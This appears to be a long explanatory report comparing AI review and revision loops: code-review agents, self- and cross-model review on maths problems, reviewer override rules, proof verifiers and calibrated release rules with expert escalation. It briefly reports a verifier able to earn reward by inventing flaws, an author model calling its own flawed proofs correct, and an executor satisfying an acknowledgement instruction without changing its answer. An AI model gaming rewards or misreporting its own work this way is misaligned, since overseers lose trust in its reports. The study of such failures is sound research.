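Anthropic's Code Review sends several agents to look for bugs in parallel and then verifies their findings, much like Copilot's checking stage. Larger changes get more agents. According to Help Net Security's *New Claude tool uses AI agents to find bugs in pull requests*, a review costs $15 to $25 on average. In Anthropic's internal use, 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines received findings, with an average of 7.5 per pull request. For those under 50 lines, 31% received findings, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

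Precision could be below 99% despite that last figure, because an engineer who thinks a comment is wrong may just ignore it, and most people do not fill in feedback forms for software. These numbers also describe only how much the panel reports. None of them compares the panel with a single reviewer, which might have reported much of the same for a fraction of the price.

GitHub's Rubber Duck does come with a comparison. A model from another family criticises a coding agent's work after the agent drafts a plan, after it completes a complicated piece of programming, and after it writes tests but before it runs them. The agent can also ask for help when it gets stuck. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* reports that in the first version, a Claude model did the work and GPT-5.4 reviewed it. The feature was generally available by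 June 2026.

GitHub tested Rubber Duck on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, using Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model than Anthropic's Claude Opus. Sonnet with Rubber Duck closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and Opus alone. On long tasks involving at least three files, it scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone, and 4.8% higher on the hardest of them. In one case, the reviewer found that a proposed scheduler would exit as soon as it started, without running any jobs. In another, it found a loop that overwrote the same entry on every pass, which would have silently dropped three of the four categories from a search.

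GitHub measured these gains against an agent with no second model. It did not report how much Sonnet would have gained from review by a second Sonnet in a fresh session, so the test cannot separate the benefit of using another model family from the benefit of any review. The published results also omit cost. If Sonnet and GPT-5.4 together cost as much as Opus, a team would do better to pay for Opus, which still scored higher.

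## Mathematics and planning: sending work back for revision

GitHub's results for Rubber Duck give a single score for the whole revision loop, which can fail at detection, uptake or repair. Olympiad problems, which are hard problems from mathematics competitions, are useful for studying these steps separately. Many have one short answer, so a program can mark every version of the work.

### Counting repairs and damage

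Only repairs and damage change accuracy, so

final accuracy = initial accuracy + repairs − damage,

with each term a share of all problems. Swapping one wrong answer for another costs money but no accuracy.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, recorded what happened after every rejection on 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a large collection of competition problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, attempted each problem once and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged all 100 solutions without seeing the correct answers: Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that could solve almost none of the problems. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Flash-Lite used the criticism to revise it once.

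| | Self-review | Reviewer from another family | Weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Wrong answers then changed | 32 | 24 | 0 |
| Repairs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Right answers rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Self-review found 85% of the errors and the outside reviewer found 56%, yet self-review helped less. One reason is that self-review rejected 59 of the 100 solutions, including 35% of the correct ones, while the outside reviewer rejected only 2% of the correct ones. Tanveer concludes that a better reviewer is mainly better at choosing which solutions to reject.

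That damage explains only three points of the six-point gap in final accuracy. The other three come from repairs, where self-review should have done better because it found 14 more errors. When the outside reviewer correctly rejected an answer, Flash-Lite changed it 89% of the time, and half of the new answers were right. When Flash-Lite correctly rejected its own answer, it changed it 78% of the time, and 28% of the new answers were right. Flash-Lite revised the answers in both cases, so either the outside reviewer's criticism was more useful or the errors it found were easier to fix.

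Several of these differences could be due to chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain the outside reviewer's 12-point gain over no review (p = 0.0005, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the review made no difference) or the gap in false rejections. But self-review's six-point gain is not statistically significant (p = 0.146), nor is the difference between 58% and 64% (p = 0.238) or the difference in how often a changed answer turned out right (p = 0.096). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that outside review leads to higher accuracy than self-review.

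Self-review did little damage mostly because Flash-Lite rarely changed the right answers that the review rejected. Of the 18 such answers, it kept 15 and changed three, all to wrong ones. In one case, the reviewer cited a theorem about triangles to reject a correct count of 17 circles, and Flash-Lite changed the answer to 7. If Flash-Lite had changed all 18 to wrong answers, accuracy would have fallen to 43%.

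The balance also depends on the author's initial accuracy. Self-review corrected 19% of the wrong answers and made 6% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, an author who starts at 90% would gain about 2 points from corrections and lose about 5 to new errors. Gains and losses would be equal at an initial accuracy of about 76%, so the same reviewer could help a weak author but harm a strong one.

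Flash-Lite used an average of 668 tokens per problem without review, 2,207 with self-review, and 3,511 with the outside reviewer. The last total would have been enough for five separate solutions and a majority vote, which Tanveer did not try. The weak reviewer doubled token use and changed nothing. It approved an answer of 6 where the correct answer was 133, and praised the calculation. All three reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. A rate limit also cut off 16% of the outside reviewer's verdicts, and these counted as approvals. It might have found more errors without those cuts.

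### When most revisions are wrong

Flash-Lite's revisions often replaced one wrong answer with another, and this seems to be common. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) tested five models on mathematics and science questions. Either one model reviewed its own answer, or three copies of a model read each other's answers over five rounds. In each of the 14 combinations of model, test and method that the researchers analysed, between 53% and 94% of changed answers were wrong.

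The accounting identity shows that adding agents or rounds can raise expected accuracy even if this share doesn't fall, although Nilayam and colleagues infer that it can't. In one of their own tests, GPT-4.1 debated problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2% even though 84% of the changed answers were wrong. Most of the starting answers were wrong, so there were more errors to correct than right answers to lose. Most of the gain came in the first round, which they think may be the effect of majority voting.

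Loops can lower accuracy too. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 66.5% to 64.5%. In the debates, the weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B, dropped from 42% to 33% on school arithmetic. These drops are hard to reconcile with the paper's figure that under 2% of changes began from a right answer. GPT-4.1 changed about 22% of its science answers, and a third of the new answers were right. If nearly all the answers it changed had been wrong, accuracy would have risen by about seven points. Either GPT-4.1 changed far more right answers to wrong ones than the paper's figure implies, or its revisions included many answers that the marking program couldn't read.

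The study also found that models differ greatly in how readily they change their answers. On the same hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 did so in debate seven times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two began with similar accuracy. These are older models, tested without extended reasoning, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

### A precise reviewer and a discussion

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured uptake on a much larger scale, with 4,181 Omni-MATH problems. They compared four arrangements, all built from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b:

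- One agent answers once.
- One agent answers and can try again after a failure.
- A planner breaks up the problem, an executor solves it, and a reviewer sends the answer back or approves it for submission.
- Three agents discuss a shared answer, and all three must approve it before they submit it.

An evaluator with access to the correct answer marked each submission. Every arrangement except the first could submit up to three times and received a hint after each failure. The hints did not reveal the answer.

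| | One answer | One agent, retries | Planner, executor, reviewer | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in the end | 56.8% | 78.8% | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Solved at first submission | 56.8% | 57.4% | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Average tokens per problem | 18,385 | 48,123 | 400,351 | 616,499 |
| Average evaluator calls | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.19 | 1.35 |

Few users have an evaluator that already knows the answer, so the first submissions are closer to ordinary review. On those, the pipeline with a reviewer beat the single agent by 15 points, and the discussion beat it by 21. After the evaluator's feedback, the leads shrank to 6 and 10 points. Being told that an answer was wrong gave the single agent much of the benefit that agents in the teams got from checking each other's work, and it used far fewer tokens.

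The discussion used 13 times as many tokens as the single agent with retries and 34 times as many as a single answer. Going from one answer to retries took about 135,000 more tokens per extra problem solved, compared with about 5.5 million for going from retries to either team. Yang and colleagues did not test a single agent with 20 or 30 attempts and a majority vote, so the gain from the team structure itself is unknown.

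Omni-MATH sorts its problems into ten tiers of difficulty. The table leaves out tiers 3 and 10, which have 20 and 15 problems.

| Solved in the end, by tier | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% | 38% | 29% | 30% | 21% |
| One agent, retries | 99% | 93% | 86% | 78% | 69% | 61% | 69% | 66% |
| Planner, executor, reviewer | 99% | 95% | 88% | 83% | 79% | 77% | 84% | 82% |
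| Discussion | 99% | 95% | 93% | 89% | 83% | 81% | 87% | 84% |

On the two easiest tiers, the teams add at most about two points over one agent with retries, because almost nothing is left to repair. On tiers 6 to 9, the pipeline adds 10 to 16 points and the discussion adds 14 to 20. Using discussion on every problem would mean spending a good part of the money on problems that one agent could already solve.

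The pipeline's reviewer was more precise, with 86.1% of its warnings pointing to real errors, compared with 64.4% in the discussion. The discussion found more of the errors, though (87% against 75%). After a correct criticism, the next answer changed only 33.6% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 93.5% in the discussion. The pipeline's executor receives criticism as separate advice, which it can acknowledge and then ignore, while the three agents in the discussion share one answer and can't submit it until they all approve.

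Repair rates differed even more than uptake. The pipeline fixed 5.1% of the errors its reviewer correctly flagged, and the discussion fixed 28.6%. Higher uptake accounts for a factor of about 2.8. The remaining factor of two comes from better revisions, since a changed answer was right 15.1% of the time in the pipeline and 30.6% in the discussion. If the pipeline had matched the discussion's uptake without making better revisions, it would have fixed about 14% of those errors.

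One published example shows why following a reviewer's advice is not always enough. The correct answer was 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, and the executor had written 1. The reviewer rightly objected and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), but the pipeline submitted 1 anyway. Yang and colleagues present this as a useful criticism that went unused, but the reviewer's answer is also very slightly too small, so the executor would still have been wrong if it had adopted it.

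High uptake also means that agents act on more bad criticism. When a reviewer objected to a right answer, the answer stayed right 92% of the time in the pipeline and 71% in the discussion. Counting both the wrong answers it fixed and the right answers it spoiled, review added a net 5.8 points per attempt in the pipeline and 6.7 in the discussion. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the pipeline failed and retried more often, so its attempts included more hard problems. But they are close enough to suggest that uptake explains only part of the discussion's advantage. Agents in a discussion also propose answers to each other before the approval stage, which may give them a better answer to start from.

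Two attempts to raise uptake within the pipeline lowered it instead. Requiring the executor to acknowledge each criticism also reduced final accuracy, from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could satisfy this instruction by writing the acknowledgement and leaving its answer unchanged. Putting the criticism directly into the executor's working text raised accuracy to 86.3%, but uptake, at about a quarter, was still lower than in the original pipeline, so higher measured uptake does not explain the small gain.

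The ranking changed when Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 835 problems with Gemma 3, a smaller Google model. The pipeline solved 65.6%, one agent with retries 60.5%, and the discussion 58.7%. The discussion made 130 model calls per problem, compared with seven for the single agent. It scored lowest even though its uptake was 74%, compared with 9% in the pipeline. This may be because the small model's criticism was poor and the agents followed it too readily.

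### Letting the reviewer overrule the author

Some systems avoid the problem of uptake by letting the reviewer replace the author's decision. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested this on 96 artificial planning tasks. Each task has seven possible policies and seven parties, whose preferences are points in space. The chosen policy must lie within a set distance of one protected party, and the best policy that meets this condition is the one with the smallest total weighted distance from all the parties.

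One copy of a model proposes a policy and a second copy reviews it. Under free override, the reviewer's recommendation always takes effect. Under the evidence rule, it takes effect only if the reviewer gives figures showing that the proposal breaks the distance limit and the recommended replacement doesn't, and a program confirms those figures. Both rules use the same reviews, so they differ only in the reviewer's power.

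| | No review | Free override | Override with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best policy chosen | 8 of 96 | 3 (2 repairs, 7 damaged) | 9 (1 repair, 0 damaged) |
| Mistral-Small-24B, best policy chosen | 4 of 96 | 6 (6 repairs, 4 damaged) | 4 (0 repairs, 0 damaged) |

For Qwen, free override was worse than no review, and the evidence rule beat free override by 6 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 12.5). For Mistral, free override scored 2 points higher than the evidence rule, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence rule did better at keeping within the distance limit, by 7 points for Qwen and 1 point for Mistral.

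The models rarely found the best policy themselves, so Ali also gave the reviewers 96 proposals that were already correct. With free override, each model made 85 of them incorrect. The evidence rule protected all 96 by design, since nobody can prove that a correct proposal breaks the limit. It also blocks every improvement to a proposal that is allowed but not the best. In a second set of tasks, on choosing public projects within a budget, this lowered Qwen's score on such proposals by 51 points and Mistral's by 88. The evidence rule was the better choice for Qwen if more than 46% of the proposals that broke no rule were already the best available, and for Mistral if more than 68% were.

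Offering the reviewer a milder option did not reliably help. Ali let the reviewer keep the proposal, replace it or escalate the case. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but also 19 of 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model escalated once in 144 reviews, so designers can't assume that a reviewer will escalate just because it is allowed to.

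These are small models on toy problems. The program that checked the evidence had all the data, so a few more lines of code could have picked the best of the seven policies without a reviewer. The evidence rule is more useful for real plans, such as budgets, where checking that a limit has been broken is easy but finding the best alternative is hard.

### Proofs that a program can check

A proof has no short answer to compare with an answer key, and a faulty argument can reach a correct conclusion. One solution is to write the proof in a formal language, in which a program called a compiler checks every step. If the formal statement of the problem is correct, any proof that compiles is also correct, so a revision loop can safely stop at the first one accepted.

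*OProver* (2026) measured how much revision helps a system that writes proofs, sends them to the compiler and uses the error messages to revise those that fail. It compared this method with writing 32 proofs and revising none. The table gives the percentage of problems that models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters solved on five tests.

| Test | 8B, no revision | 32B, no revision | 8B, revision | 32B, revision |
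|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathOlympiad | 15.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 22.8 |
| MiniF2F | 87.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 93.3 |
| ProofNet | 22.4 | 25.8 | 31.9 | 33.2 |
| ProverBench | 50.6 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| PutnamBench | 5.7 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.3 |

On all five tests, the small model with revision beat the model four times its size without revision. When neither model revised, the larger one scored 0.7 to 3.4 points higher than the small one, while revision raised the small model's scores by 3.3 to 9.5 points. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts that revision allows rather than from the compiler's messages. Even so, this is good evidence that revising with a reliable checker can improve results more than using a stronger model.

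### Proofs that only a reader can check

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, and a checker can misjudge them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes and reviews such proofs. The researchers first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof a low score for invented reasons, so they trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real. Copilot's Balanced tier has a similar checking stage, but this one runs during training. By the second model's own scoring, the quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

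They also found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the author for admitting its errors as well as for good proofs. The final model does both jobs, and on the hardest problems it works as follows:

1. It writes 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times.
2. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its reviews, preferring those that report a flaw.
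3. It writes a revised proof for each pair and adds the new proofs to the pool.
4. It repeats the selection and revision for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 of its reviews.

The first step alone takes 4,096 reviews per problem, and each later round produces 512 new proofs. Requiring 64 approvals makes the test strict. If each review has an independent 5% chance of catching a subtle flaw, a flawed proof passes all 64 less than 4% of the time. But if each review has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, a correct proof passes only 53% of the time, so it matters that the verifier doesn't report flaws that don't exist.

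The reviews are not independent, though, because the same model writes the proof and all the reviews. A mistake it never recognises will pass every time. Thousands of revisions give such a mistake many chances to appear, so an answer that passes only after several rounds may be less trustworthy than one that passes the first time.

Human experts graded the model's best proofs for problems from three competitions. The model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, which is gold-medal standard in both. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120; the top human score was 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 reviews, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. These results ease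 the concern about shared blind spots, but they cover only 24 problems.

These results show that a specially trained model combined with hybrid review works very well. They don't show how much the hybrid review adds, because Shao and colleagues published no competition scores for the same model without it. Their closest test let the model revise its work up to seven times on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO. The average score rose substantially with more revisions, but the marks came from a verifier they had trained themselves. In single attempts at 91 easier problems, with no revision, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category, again as scored by that verifier.

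A loop can also do well without a specially trained model. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reached the gold-medal standard with publicly available models. The verifier is instructed to find errors but not fix them, and to separate mistakes that break the argument from steps that merely lack justification. When it finds a mistake that breaks the argument, it skips everything that depends on that mistake and checks the rest, so the model that wrote the proof gets a list of separate problems instead of one error reported many times.

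Revision may not be necessary at this level. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) notes that a system called Nomos achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam by writing many proofs in parallel, scoring them and combining the results, without sending any back with criticism. Nomos also used a specially trained model, so its success doesn't show whether revision would have been a better use of the same computing.

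## Financial questions: revision followed by escalation to experts

A loop that revises formal proofs can stop at the first one that compiles. Most office work has no such automatic check, so the loop has to stop when a reviewer who is sometimes wrong approves the answer. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) studied a hybrid that adds escalation to this kind of loop. An AI system revises its answer until an AI reviewer scores it highly enough, and any task that doesn't reach that score within a set number of rounds goes to a human expert.

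They tested the hybrid on questions about the annual reports of large American companies. *MultiHiertt* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2022) contains 10,440 of these questions, many of which require figures from several tables and the surrounding text. One example is how fast a division's service sales grew in the year its product sales peaked. Product sales peaked in 2018, when service sales fell from $4,458 million to $4,380 million, so the answer is −1.75%. A system that wrongly uses 2017 gets +0.5%, which looks just as plausible.

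### The release rule

In each round, a generator answers the question and cites the figures it used. Cho and Sun used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, as the generator, with extended reasoning switched off. The verifier, a stronger model called GPT-6 Luna, checks the answer against the report, scores it from 0 to 1 and writes up to 100 words of feedback, which must not reveal the correct number. The generator then revises its answer. The verifier doesn't see its earlier verdicts, which avoids the problem Song suspected in repeat reviews within one conversation.

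A release rule has two settings, a score threshold and a round limit. The system releases the first answer that reaches the threshold within the round limit. If no answer does, it passes the task to an expert. The automation rate is the share of tasks the system releases, and the released error rate is the share of released answers that are wrong.

### Why more rounds release more answers but not always better ones

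Suppose the system attempts 100 questions with a threshold of 0.90.

| Round limit | Newly released | Wrong among these | Total released | Total wrong | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 40 | 2 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 30 | 6 | 70 | 8 | 11.4% |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 90 | 8 | 8.9% |

Raising the round limit can add releases but not remove any, so the automation rate never falls. The released error rate is an average over all releases, so it rises if the new ones are worse than the earlier ones and falls if they are better.

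A higher threshold doesn't guarantee better quality either. A correct answer that scores 0.92 passes at a threshold of 0.90. At 0.95, the generator has to revise it and may introduce an error, and the wrong version could then pass with a score of 0.96.

Later releases are likely to be worse for two reasons. The questions still open after the first round tend to be harder, and each round gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. If the verifier passes wrong answers 5% of the time, independently in each round, a question that the generator never gets right has a 40% chance of leading to a released answer within ten rounds. Cho and Sun (2026) proved a general version of this in an earlier paper, *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* If the chance of a false pass never drops below some fixed level, a loop without a round limit will eventually release an answer even to a question it can't solve.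 They compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers keep testing their data until something looks significant.

Feedback can make the problem worse because it helps the generator find wrong answers that the verifier scores highly. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, simulated a search in which the verifier's highest scores gradually moved from the correct target to a neighbouring one over 50 rounds, so the search could keep scoring highly while moving towards the wrong target. They propose a stopping rule that compares recent scores with those from past runs whose correct answers are known. With the tolerance set at 10%, the rule accepted a wrong proposal in about 8% of simulated runs.

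Cho and Sun's newer method is simpler. Experts judge the answers that the whole loop releases, so the measured error rate already includes the effect of giving wrong answers several chances to pass review.

### Choosing a rule with expert judgments

The organisation chooses its release rule in a pilot, before it relies on the system:

1. It lists the rules it would consider. Cho and Sun used thresholds of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 and round limits from one to ten, which makes 30 rules.
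2. It assigns each pilot task to one of the thresholds at random and runs the loop until an answer passes or ten rounds are up. An expert judges every answer that passes. The other tasks need no judgment but still count towards the automation rate.
3. It uses each judgment for every round limit that would have released the same answer. An answer that first passes in round three counts for limits of three to ten.
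4. It runs a binomial test on each rule. The test gives the probability of seeing so few errors if the true released error rate were exactly at the tolerance, here 5%. A very low probability is evidence that the true rate is below 5%.
5. It makes the tests stricter to allow for the number of rules, and approves the rules that still pass.
6. It chooses the approved rule with the highest automation rate in the pilot. If no rule passes, experts do all the work.

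The test in step 4 requires at least 59 releases to approve one rule chosen in advance, even if none of them is wrong. If 5% of releases were wrong, the probability of seeing no errors in k releases would be 0.95ᵏ, which must be no more than 0.05 for 95% confidence. It is 0.051 for 58 releases and 0.048 for 59. If one of the releases is wrong, the minimum rises to 93.

Testing many rules increases the number of releases needed. If 30 rules were all just above the tolerance and each independently had a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 79% of the time. Dividing the 5% allowance equally among the 30 rules keeps the chance of any such pass to at most 5%, but raises the requirement to 125 error-free releases. Cho and Sun use a refinement called the weighted Holm correction. It starts with a similar division, and each time a rule passes, the remaining rules share its part of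 the allowance. The correction works even when the tests are not independent, which matters here because different rules share judgments.

In their experiments, Cho and Sun accept 90% confidence. They give a larger share of the allowance to the three rules with a ten-round limit, since these have the highest automation rate at each threshold. The table shows how many judged releases are enough for approval at a 5% tolerance.

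| Errors found | One rule, 95% confidence | 30 rules with equal shares, 95% confidence | Cho and Sun's ten-round rules, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 125 | 88 |
| One | 93 | 170 | 128 |
| Two | 124 | 208 | 163 |

A rule needs far more judgments when its true error rate is close to the tolerance. In simulations with a 10% tolerance, reliably reaching the target automation rate took 600 judgments when the true error rate was 5% and 16,300 when it was 9%. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this steep increase by running the AI system more often, because extra runs show how many answers pass but not how many are right.

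### Results on the financial questions

Revision raised accuracy from 53.6% in the first round to 78.3% in the second and 88.7% in the tenth. About 11% of the answers were still wrong after ten rounds, so the system needed a rule for choosing which ones to release.

Cho and Sun set aside 1,000 questions for testing and drew pilot tasks from the other 7,495. They repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of expert judgments. They compared their method with simple rules that use only the verifier's scores and release an answer after several high scores in a row.

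| Method | Expert judgments | Automation rate | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated rule | 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Calibrated rule | 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| Calibrated rule | 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Calibrated rule | 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores of at least 0.90 | 0 | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores of at least 0.90 | 0 | 81.60% | 6.74% |
| Three scores of at least 0.95 | 0 | 82.10% | 7.43% |
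| Five scores of at least 0.95 | 0 | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three scores of 1.00 | 0 | 1.30% | 0.00% |
| Five scores of 1.00 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.00% |

The gradual rise from 2.50% to 24.17% comes from averaging calibrations that mostly released either 25% of the test answers or none. The 25% came from the rule with a threshold of 1.00 and a limit of ten rounds. With 1,000 judgments, only three of the 30 calibrations selected this rule, and the other 27 sent every task to experts. With 5,000 judgments, 29 of the 30 selected it. An organisation that calibrates once can therefore expect to automate about a quarter of these questions or none of them.

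The steady error rate of 1.20% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same rule kept releasing the same answers to the same test questions. Three of 250 answers were wrong, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 3.5%, which is still well below the tolerance. The 30 calibrations also overlapped heavily, because collecting 5,000 judgments used roughly 90% or more of the pilot questions. Calibrations on fresh sets of 5,000 judgments might not succeed 29 times out of 30.

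The experts spent most of their effort on rules with lower thresholds. Nearly every task produced a passing answer at 0.90 or 0.95, but only a quarter did at 1.00, so only about one judgment in eight or nine concerned 1.00, the threshold that proved useful. That is roughly 110 to 130 of 1,000 judgments, few enough for a single error to block approval. An organisation with good reason to choose the strictest threshold in advance could avoid most of this work, but it would not learn whether a looser one was safe.

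The simple rules either let too many errors through or released almost nothing. The best of them, which required five scores of at least 0.95, came close to the 5% tolerance. It released 769 answers, of which 44 (5.72%) were wrong, and the uncertainty around that rate includes rates below 5%. Experts could also calibrate such rules by judging the answers the rules release. A rule requiring six or seven high scores might have met the tolerance and automated far more than 25% of the questions, but Cho and Sun did not include one among their 30. Their results show that raw scores can't be trusted without calibration, but not that a single top score is the best signal to calibrate.

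The value of collecting 5,000 judgments depends on how many tasks will follow. Zhao and colleagues gave two professionals three hours to answer 60 questions, or three minutes per question. If judging an answer takes as long as answering the question, 5,000 judgments take 250 hours, and a system that automates a quarter of the work needs about 20,000 further tasks to save that much time. The pilot adds fewer hours if it consists of work the experts had to do anyway. The AI calls were cheap by comparison, costing about $317 for nearly 89,000 answers and their reviews.

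### One round compared with several

Cho and Sun published no one-round results for the full set of questions, so the study doesn't show how much of the 25% automation rate a single review would have achieved. They do compare round limits on 1,676 harder questions, most of which need at least three steps of calculation. The figures for this comparison come from the 1,476 hard questions they used for calibration.

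| Threshold | Round limit | Released | Wrong | Automation rate | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 468 | 63 | 31.71% | 13.46% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 928 | 134 | 62.87% | 14.44% |
| 1.00 | 1 | 32 | 2 | 2.17% | 6.25% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 270 | 4 | 18.29% | 1.48% |

At a threshold of 0.90, 13.46% of the answers that passed in the first round were wrong, compared with 24.68% of those that first passed in a later round. The second round was only slightly worse than the first, with 71 errors in 460 new releases (15%), so the rounds after it must have been much worse. Even if every remaining question had eventually produced a release, about a third of the answers released from the third round onwards would have been wrong.

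Accuracy on the hard questions rose from 33% to 78% over ten rounds, and the errors in later releases don't show that revision was making the answers worse. Those releases were answers to questions the generator had failed to settle at first, so they would probably have contained more errors even if every revision had helped.

At a threshold of 1.00, the pattern reversed. The error rate among released answers fell from 6.25% with one round (two errors in 32 answers) to 1.48% with ten, because only two of the 238 answers released in rounds two to ten were wrong. With so few answers in the first round, this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.07 on these counts). Automation rose from 2% to 18%, an increase far too large to be due to chance. The extra rounds were clearly useful for a system that releases only answers with the top score.

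Some of the benefit may have come from scoring answers again rather than repairing them. On the full test set, a quarter of the questions received a score of 1.00 at least once in ten rounds, but only 1.3% received it three times in a row. The verifier seems to give its top score erratically, even to correct answers, so one that scores 0.97 in one round may get 1.00 in the next. If so, scoring the same answer several times would produce part of the gain without revision.

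The budgets in these comparisons were unequal, since one round takes two model calls and ten rounds take up to 20. Cho and Sun also didn't test GPT-6 Luna as the model writing the answers. It is the stronger model and already reads the whole report in every round, so having it answer once might have cost less than having it repeatedly review a weaker model's answers.

When Cho and Sun applied their calibration to the hard questions with a 5% tolerance, it approved no rule in any of 30 attempts, even with 800 judgments. The best rule's error rate of 1.48% was well within the tolerance, but there wasn't enough evidence to approve it. Approval requires 88 judged releases with no errors, and the whole pool of 1,476 questions would provide only about 90, because a third of the questions would go to the threshold of 1.00 and 18% of those would produce a release. With a 10% tolerance, 43 error-free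 releases are enough, and 22 of the 30 calibrations approved the rule after 800 judgments. In those 22, the rule automated about 14.5% of the test questions and released no wrong answers. The other eight sent everything to experts, so the average automation rate over all 30 was 10.6%.

### What the guarantee depends on

With at least 90% probability, the rule chosen by the calibration has a true released error rate of no more than 5%. This guarantee holds even if the verifier is bad, because a bad verifier will fail to produce a rule that passes. However, the expert judgments must be correct, future tasks must be like those in the pilot, and the models must stay the same.

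Errors in the judgments matter most when experts accept wrong answers. If experts overlook 40% of the errors, a rule with a true error rate of 8% will appear to have a rate of 4.8%, and collecting more judgments will only make the organisation more confident in the wrong number. Even professionals find these questions difficult. The two professionals Zhao and colleagues tested matched the answer key exactly on 83% of their 60 questions, although some mismatches may have been errors in the key. Experts can also make mistakes in their own answers to the escalated tasks, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

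In Cho and Sun's own case study, an automatic grader first marked 25,117 of the 84,950 answers correct. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, then checked the grading against the source reports, and a researcher settled the ambiguous cases. No panel of finance experts judged the answers. The review changed 45,275 labels from wrong to right and only 190 from right to wrong, although the same answer could appear in several rounds, so there were fewer separate decisions than changed labels. Some changes were clearly justified. For example, the answer key for a question about Citigroup's pension plans gave −$252 million because it left out two items in the company's report, and the researcher accepted the correct figure of −$198 million. But more than half of the final labels depend on a review that mostly overturned rejections and used a model from the same company as the generator and the verifier.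 If all three models misread a table in the same way, a wrong answer could pass the verifier and count as correct in the results. Cho and Sun also excluded 377 questions whose answers they could not settle, and a working system would still have to handle questions like these.

The second condition held in the case study because Cho and Sun split the questions at random. In practice, tasks may change when companies adopt a new accounting standard or clients start asking harder questions. Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method, which requires past and future runs to be alike.

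Cho and Sun's earlier paper shows how quickly small changes can weaken a guarantee. It uses a different stopping rule, which compares each score with the scores of past wrong answers and adds up the evidence over the rounds. The rule keeps the probability of releasing an answer to a task the system can't solve at or below α. If the probabilities in each round differ from the assumed ones by at most ε, and one round can multiply the evidence by at most M, the limit after T rounds becomes α(1 + Mε)ᵀ. With ε at 2%, M at 5 and ten rounds, a limit of 5% rises to 13%. This is a worst case, but the limit rises with every round, so long loops need more accurate calibration than short ones.

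The third condition is easy to break by accident. Replacing the generator, updating the verifier or rewriting either one's instructions changes which answers pass, so the old judgments no longer apply. The new version may well be better, but the organisation needs another pilot to find out.

Even if all three conditions hold, the guarantee limits only the average error rate. The 250 answers released in the test contained three errors, a rate of 1.2%. If ten of those answers had concerned pension liabilities and included all three errors, the error rate for pensions would have been 30%. The test also counts every wrong answer equally, whether it misstates a growth rate by a tenth of a point or reports a loss as a profit. An organisation could separately calibrate the tasks where errors matter more to it, using a lower tolerance, but it would need many more judgments. At a 1% tolerance, even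 a single rule chosen in advance needs 299 error-free releases for 95% confidence.

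## Rating AI answers: panels of judges, tiers and human escalation

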